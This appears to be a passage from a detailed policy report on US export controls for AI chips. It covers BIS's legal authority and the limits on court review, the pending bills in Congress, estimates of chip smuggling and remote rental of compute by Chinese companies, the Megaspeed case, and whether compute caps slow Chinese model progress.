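An operator that was already above 12 million TPP before the rule needs a license by February, even if it has changed nothing since November 19. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify the prohibition that this license would lift. BIS may be relying on its power to refuse the next shipment of chips.

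The dispute over past rentals, by contrast, is about what BIS's own 2023 regulation means. Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". Courts generally require a regulator to give fair notice of what is illegal before it punishes anyone. If BIS tried to fine an operator, two published opinions supporting the opposite reading would be good evidence for the operator.

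BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act also weakens its case. According to WilmerHale, BIS urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed new authority. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would "provide for control of remote access of items" under ECRA. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the bill would let the Commerce Department license the access itself if the department determined that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. BIS would not need to find a shipment or a change of use. The bill could apparently also cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, which the November rule does not cover.

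BIS changed its position although the relevant definitions in the statute stayed the same. This is stronger evidence against it than its request for legislation or the bill. An agency may ask for legislation to settle a doubt, so the request does not prove that BIS lacked the power. Courts are also reluctant to conclude much from a bill that passed only one chamber.

After declaring an emergency, the president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to restrict cloud services that American companies provide to Chinese customers. The restrictions would cover Microsoft's or Oracle's operations in Malaysia more easily than those of a Malaysian operator with no American owner.

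### Who could sue, and how little a court may review

Challenges to federal regulations normally rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). It requires most agencies to propose a rule and consider comments before adopting it, and it lets courts reject decisions that are unreasonable or poorly explained. Section 4821 exempts BIS's work under ECRA from both provisions. BIS can therefore put a cap into effect on the day it publishes it, as it did with the H200 rule, and a company can't use the APA to argue that 790 million TPP was an arbitrary number.

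The National Academies noted that the 1979 act was the only major export control law that exempted Commerce from APA review. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States concluded that the exemption was unnecessary and recommended repealing it and designing court review to limit the burden on foreign policy and national security. Congress later included a similar exemption in ECRA despite that recommendation.

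Companies can still make three kinds of legal argument. They can claim that BIS violated the Constitution, for instance by taxing exports, or that it acted entirely outside its powers. If the government prosecutes or fines them, they can also argue in their defense that the rule was invalid.

The Chinese textile company Changji Esquel made the second argument after BIS put it on a list of restricted companies over alleged forced labor in Xinjiang. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company was unlikely to show that BIS had clearly exceeded its authority. In 2021, however, a judge blocked the Pentagon from designating the phone maker Xiaomi a Chinese military company. The Pentagon had acted under a statute that lacked ECRA's exemption, so the judge could examine whether the Pentagon's evidence and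 reasoning were good enough.

The Supreme Court restated in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that a challenger of this kind must generally show that the agency violated a specific prohibition in a statute. A country allocation would probably survive this test, because ECRA does not prohibit one. The revenue share is more vulnerable, because the fee ban is a specific prohibition of the kind the test requires. The remote access rule falls in between, because ECRA does not clearly authorize every part of it but contains no ban on regulating cloud services.

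Until 2024, BIS could also have relied on *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a law means. They give more weight to an agency's view if it has been consistent, but BIS has not been consistent about remote access.

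The effect on BIS may still be limited. The Court based *Loper Bright* largely on the APA, and the part it relied on does not apply to BIS's work under ECRA. The Court also recognized that Congress sometimes deliberately leaves a choice to an agency, and ECRA does so with phrases such as "as appropriate". *Loper Bright* would matter most if BIS penalized a company, such as an operator in Osaka, for an unlicensed transfer. The judge in that case would have to decide what "end-use" means and would have little reason to defer to BIS's interpretation.

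Few companies want to take a dispute with BIS that far. A data center operator that fights BIS still needs chips from suppliers that BIS regulates, and exporters often settle. In 2023, for example, the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over foreign-made drives it had sold to Huawei. The case depended on a foreign direct product rule, but because Seagate settled, no judge ruled on how far ECRA allows BIS to regulate foreign-made goods.

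Congress kept some oversight. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section requires the president to notify congressional committees before changing the regulations. The exemption also doesn't cover the Congressional Review Act, which GAO applied in its decision on the unenforced caps.

### Bills in Congress in December 2026

Congress could settle many of these questions by amending ECRA or limiting what BIS may approve. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3, Senator Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to put three chip bills into the final defense bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act concern chip exports, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment.

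| Bill | What it would do | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licenses for China | Approved for the final defense bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Require security mechanisms that show which country an exported chip is in | Approved for the final defense bill, not yet law |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority over Chinese buyers | Removed from the previous year's defense bill |
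| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department license remote access itself | Passed by the House, waiting in the Senate |

The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced in the House, would let Congress stop a license only by enacting a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A president who wanted to sell H200s could therefore do so unless two-thirds of both chambers voted to override the veto. Members would still learn about large approvals before the chips shipped, because the bill requires notice to Congress. By contrast, Mast published the H200 license records in 2026, months after BIS had issued the licenses. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January.

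ECRA provides no clear legal basis for the H200 rule's protection of American buyers. The GAIN AI Act would have provided one, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress dropped it. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, accused Huang of now favoring a principle that Nvidia had spent $5 million to defeat. Huang said he did not know the bill's details.

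Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, argues against this year's package by citing a law he voted for in 1998. That law put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. The article also quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association, which called the proposed chip-security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The satellite example is a reasonable argument against writing technical controls into a statute, because BIS can revise a threshold in a day, while Congress did not let the president move commercial satellites back to the lighter rules until 2013. It is a weaker objection to requiring BIS to notify Congress about licenses.

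Representative Mike Lawler brought up the Remote Access Security Act in the House on January 12 under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The House passed it 369 to 22 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee (The Lobby News, *Remote Access Security Act*), but it was not among the three bills Scott approved for the defense package.

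Bills that have not passed both chambers expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both the House and the Senate. Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act would have to reintroduce it, about six weeks before BIS's deadline for existing data centers.

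## Can caps be enforced, and do they work?

A cap with a sound legal basis can still fail in practice. To enforce one, BIS needs to know how many chips a country or company has received and whether they are still there. Even with an accurate count, a cap achieves little if buyers can smuggle chips, rent them, switch to Chinese ones or build equally good models with fewer.

### What BIS can count

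BIS has several records of the chip trade, each with a large gap.

| Record | What BIS can learn from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| License applications | Buyer, destination and aggregate TPP | Sales that need no license |
| U.S. export filings | Shipments that leave the United States | Chips that go straight from Taiwan to the buyer |
| Monthly reports, since November 2026 | Chips sent to American-owned recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | The rest of the world |
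| Foreign customs data | Value of the servers that cross a border | Usually the chip model and the final owner |

BIS can count most new chips going to Malaysia but not those going to India or Poland, where ordinary sales need no license. It would have to restore a license requirement for India and Poland before it could set a cap on either.

None of these records shows whether a chip is still where the seller delivered it. Someone has to visit to find out. In the mid-2020s BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, most covering several countries, so it depends heavily on host governments.

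That cooperation has been poor in Southeast Asia. Singapore's authorities complained in November 2026 that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in a 2025 investigation of chip buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The United States expects Malaysia to monitor AI chips, but Malaysia requires no license to import them. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on December 1, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked Washington for a list of buyers, and Malaysia is waiting for it.

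Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to report which country they are in. One method, which BIS suggested to validated end users in 2025, is to time a signal's round trip between the chip and a trusted server. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, within 5 milliseconds of sending a signal, the chip can be at most 500 kilometers away. A reply from Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

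A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip has not gone to China, as long as nobody can fake the chip's identity. A slow reply proves much less because busy networks also cause delays, so someone would still have to visit the site. The method would help BIS enforce a country cap but not the 12 million TPP threshold, because a chip's location does not show who is renting it.

A less technical option is more paperwork. The Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* includes draft text for an "AI chip notification requirement." Notifications would let BIS count sales in countries where it requires no license, but only the sales that people report.

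### How many chips smugglers have moved to China

Only a small part of the smuggling appears in public documents. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that reached Hong Kong or mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. C4ADS considers these numbers far too low because it counted only chips that the records named.

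Three groups have tried to estimate the total. The table gives their median estimates, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses. The CNAS figure is in chips and the others are in H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 (20,000–800,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | Based on CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

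CNAS (2025) relied partly on online advertisements. It found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s if the sellers were telling the truth. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling to China. The research group first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted that total down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected smuggling. Separately, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the estimated number of chips each one sold. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Epoch AI blended the two, giving more weight to the first.

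The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI's middle guess was 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also account for almost 90 percent of the chips in known cases: the alleged diversion of servers made by the American company Supermicro, and chips that seem to be missing from the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. No court has yet ruled on either.

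The three estimates are not fully independent, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS. It is safer to conclude that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips than to rely on any of the medians.

Even Epoch AI's lower bound of 290,000 equals almost six country allocations under the AI Diffusion Rule, and the median equals 13. (Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, which gives the B300 less weight than TPP does.)

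China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap of more than $3 billion, but so could ordinary differences in how customs agencies record goods that pass through a third port.

Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent. Some of the trade may have moved to other routes, but the drop suggests that checking chips as they leave a country can do more to stop smuggling than limiting how many enter it.

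Suspected export-control violations continued despite the permits. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers with advanced AI chips at the country's main airport in June 2026 and 30 more in October, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). In November a rack of 72 Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data center. Its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced it to a Malaysian customer that had received it as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte said it had obtained the necessary permits and a promise not to resell the rack to restricted destinations.

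A country cap would almost certainly have allowed that sale. The rack's chips total about 3.9 million TPP, so Malaysia's allocation would have covered about 200 such racks. A cap limits how many chips smugglers can obtain through one country, but they can still divert chips from shipments that fall within it.

### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case shows how slowly the U.S. government can act even when it knows about a problem. Megaspeed was founded in 2023 and had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. When Nvidia checked the company's data centers, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice one country's allocation. The gap does not prove that the chips went to China, and Megaspeed denies breaking the law.

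Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026), drawing on a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, gives most of this timeline:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | It asks Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean police inspect a Megaspeed site, and Nvidia stops selling to the company |
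| October 2025 | Senator Tom Cotton asks Commerce Secretary Lutnick to investigate |
| November 23, 2026 | The department puts Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List |

The Entity List names foreign companies that need a license for American goods, and BIS usually refuses one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the Pentagon and the State Department had supported listing Megaspeed "for months", but that Commerce had the final say. Commerce listed the company about two weeks after news broke of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom U.S. officials suspect of spying for China. China has called the spying accusation groundless. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that Commerce had not added anyone to the list since October 2025.

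The criminal case may have been a good reason to wait, because listing a company warns it about an investigation. The Justice Department had taken over the case and has still not filed charges. But the inspection in June 2025 had already alerted Megaspeed, and the pause affected the whole list, so one case cannot fully explain the delay.

It is also unclear how much the listing adds. Former U.S. official Chris McGuire objected that it would barely affect Megaspeed's access to chips made in Taiwan, because the department had left out a designation that covers more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replied that another rule already covers advanced chips worldwide. Megaspeed's license applications also now face a presumption of denial, while those of other Malaysian and Singaporean buyers are reviewed case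 by case. The article is more convincing about the newest chips, so McGuire's objection matters mainly for weaker ones.

The AI Diffusion Rule might have restrained Megaspeed, because a young company that wanted tens of thousands of chips in Malaysia would have needed either a large share of the country's allocation or validated status. But the rule would have come late, since companies had until May 2025 to comply, one month before Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

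### How much computing power China rents

The Institute for Progress (IFP) published the most widely quoted estimate of Chinese renting in October 2026. It estimated that remote access would supply about 24 percent of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and 31 percent by the end of 2027, with three-quarters of the data centers in Southeast Asia (iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026)). ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the quantities behind those shares. The table compares them with ChinaTalk's two estimates, from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in April and *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* in November.

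| Estimate | Rented (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | 37% |
| IFP, 2026 | About 1 million | 4.6 million | 24% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About 6 million, implied by the share | About 20% |
| IFP, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 31% |

The three estimates for 2026 give nearly the same figure for how much computing power China rents. They differ on what share of China's total computing power is rented, mainly because the researchers disagree about the total and because it grew during the year.

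Electricity capacity provides a rough check on IFP's estimate for 2026. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-center capacity serves the Chinese market. At Heim's ratio of 5 gigawatts for 2.5 million B200s, that half could power 350,000 B200s, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents. IFP's numbers imply a similar amount for all of Southeast Asia. The true figure for Malaysia is probably lower, since some of those data centers hold older chips or are used for ordinary cloud work, but IFP's estimate is at least physically plausible.

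The forecast for 2027 is much less certain. It requires rented computing power to grow about 2.5-fold or more in one year, but the research firm SemiAnalysis had expected the power capacity that large Chinese internet companies lease abroad to double by 2029. Newer chips do more work per watt, which narrows the difference but probably doesn't remove it. IFP also published its forecast before BIS restricted rentals, so it is better read as an estimate of what would have happened without the November rule.

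IFP itself warned that rented computing power is hard to measure, because neither cloud companies nor their Chinese customers disclose much. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would answer. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60 percent to the computing power China has at home.

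Rented chips matter more for training than their share of total computing power suggests, because they sit in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide about a third of the computing power usable for the most advanced training.

How much the November rule reduces this depends on BIS. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops would delay China's frontier computing power by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The article's headline figure is a six-month delay. The rule's exclusion for recommender systems is a large uncertainty. McGuire warned that a generous interpretation of it would create a very large loophole. The operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, which runs one of the world's biggest recommender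 systems.

Private companies were already imposing their own limits. Nvidia requires its cloud partners in Malaysia to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services, just under the 50 percent test that BIS made explicit in November. Early that month, before BIS issued the rule, Oracle canceled a reported plan to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes three benefits of leaving rentals unrestricted: the U.S. government can see what Chinese companies are doing, American cloud companies keep their customers, and Washington can threaten to cut off access later. The visibility is mostly theoretical as long as cloud companies don't have to report who their customers are. The ability to threaten a cutoff is a more substantial benefit, because an operator can end a lease in a day.

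### Whether buyers turned to Chinese chips

Opponents of the 2025 caps predicted that countries with a limited supply of American chips would buy Chinese ones. Because BIS never enforced the caps, nobody can test that prediction directly, but production figures show how many chips China could have offered.

Chinese market figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* show that Huawei shipped 812,000 AI chips inside China, more than the 200,000 that Kessler had given as its maximum for 2025. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, since Huawei could have shipped chips built around the large stock of parts that an intermediary had ordered from TSMC. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates for Huawei's two main models, 812,000 chips would equal about 270,000 to 620,000 H100s, or five to twelve country allocations.

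That weakens the supporters' argument but does not overturn it. About 150 countries were capped, and Chinese customers already wanted more chips than Huawei could make, so every chip Huawei sent to a country such as Indonesia or Poland would have made a customer in China wait longer.

Forecasters expect Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia:

- Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The share could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.
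- CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed very high Huawei production of 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and still put its output at only 4 and then 2 percent of Nvidia's.
- IFP, as quoted by Feith, expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million from American companies.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has started making a type that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

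These forecasts also bear on Brad Smith's warning that a cap would create customers for China later in the decade. If they are right, Huawei will not be able to supply the world by 2028, but it could win customers without doing so. Its most powerful current chip performs about half as well as an H100, so 100,000 of them would match one country's allocation. China could subsidize that many for a few countries it considered important, as it has done with other technology abroad.

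Inside China, by contrast, buyers have clearly turned to domestic chips. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 percent of the country's AI accelerators in 2026, up from 45 percent in 2025. Beijing's limits on Nvidia imports caused part of that shift. According to Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia hardware and rentals in 2027 but considered redirecting up to half of it after the November rule. Alibaba and ByteDance plan to rely more on chips of their own design.

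But even after moving the money, Chinese tech companies have less computing power than they wanted, because Chinese factories cannot make enough chips. The same report forecasts that Tencent's total spending will fall in 2027, and Alibaba told investors that it might lower its long-term target for data-center capacity. The controls do have a long-term drawback, because they give Chinese suppliers revenue they can use to improve their chips.

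### Which countries would have reached their allocation

Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. That leaves 18 percent for all other countries, including favored ones like Japan and Germany. If the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, as Epoch AI's sales data suggest, these other countries had about 3.6 million. The allocations for the 150 capped countries would have allowed a total of about 7.5 million.

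Most of those countries would therefore never have come near their caps. Nine large American, Chinese and European cloud companies offered AI chips in only 33 countries, according to an Oxford study reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of the 33, only Brazil is in South America and only South Africa is in Africa. The study did not count private clusters.

A few countries would have exceeded their caps long before the end of 2027. The November 2025 authorizations for G42 and Humain alone would have put the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia over theirs. In Malaysia, data centers that probably serve Chinese tenants grew even faster. By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data, those in Johor and a site across the strait in Batam, Indonesia, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. That is about 14 times one country's cap, and most of it was in Johor.

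Validated status would have raised the limit. Three national VEUs could together have had 810,000 H100s in Malaysia by the end of 2026, but BIS would probably have hesitated to approve operators whose main customers were Chinese. The caps would have blocked much of the growth in Johor's computing power, which BIS spent 2026 working out how to restrict by other means.

Early forecasts missed this growth. In 2025 the Malaysian bank Maybank calculated that a local company with validated status could install 690,000 H100s over three years for $17 billion, when the largest project in the region was $4.3 billion (TechNode Global). Maybank seems to have added the year-end limits of 100,000, 270,000 and 320,000, but these were running totals, so the actual limit was 320,000. At Maybank's prices, 320,000 chips would cost about $8 billion, still well above the largest project it knew of. But Megaspeed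 alone had bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by late 2025.

The limits on companies covered much more computing power than the country allocations did. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or some 14 million H100-equivalents. If the caps had been in force, the five could have placed up to 25 percent of that, or 3.5 million, in the middle group of countries, which equals 70 country allocations. Maybank estimated that American companies were putting only 2 to 3 percent of their planned AI investment into any one Southeast Asian market, so the 7 percent limit would have left most of them room to grow.

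### Whether fewer chips mean weaker models

A cap on chips limits models less each year, because developers keep finding ways to train the same model with less computing power. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, cites research finding that the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a country's 50,000 H100s could train a model in December 2027 that would have taken more than 1.1 million H100s in January 2025.

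Because of these improvements, a fixed cap can't permanently keep a country from gaining any particular ability. A cap of 790 million TPP would have delayed a country from training a model that could help design a weapon by a few years at most. But the leading companies use the same improvements on much larger clusters. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A country held to a fixed cap would have built better models every year but still fallen further behind those companies.

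People who argue that chip limits do not work usually cite China's progress. Its best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI training. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers would expect a lag of about 13 months based on computing power alone. IFP estimates that distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, closes roughly half of the gap. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

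Together, these figures give a rough rule. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so if it produces a 13-month lag, each doubling of the American advantage adds about three and a quarter months. (The figure is so low because the frontier advances through both larger clusters and better methods.) If the November rule removed all the rented chips, which are a third of China's computing power for advanced training, the American advantage would grow by half, which by this rule adds about two months to the lag. ChinaTalk's estimate of six months is much higher, but it measures how much later China reaches a given amount of computing power, and ChinaTalk says the gap between models is probably narrower.

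Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China cannot legally import. If DePue is right, those models are evidence that the controls leaked, and we can learn little from them about what a well-enforced limit would do. DeepSeek plans to train its next major model mainly on Huawei chips in 2027, which would be a better test.

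Supporters of limits also argue that, beyond building one good model, a company needs chips to serve each user and to run the experiments that lead to more efficient methods. Egan expects the advantages of having more chips to reinforce each other. Distillation does not help with serving users, because a copied model takes as many chips to run as an original of the same size. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Too few chips could explain this, but so could lower prices and free open models.

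The first weeks after the November rule gave some evidence. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model, due in November, was behind schedule, and a source told Reuters that the restrictions could push it into 2027. Someone familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its computing power abroad. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports both but also points to another cause, which is that American companies had been disrupting Chinese distillation since at least September. GLM-5.5 was also already late within days of the rule taking effect, so the rule can hardly have caused the whole delay.

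Whether two months or six would justify the cost depends on how large a lead the United States needs. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.
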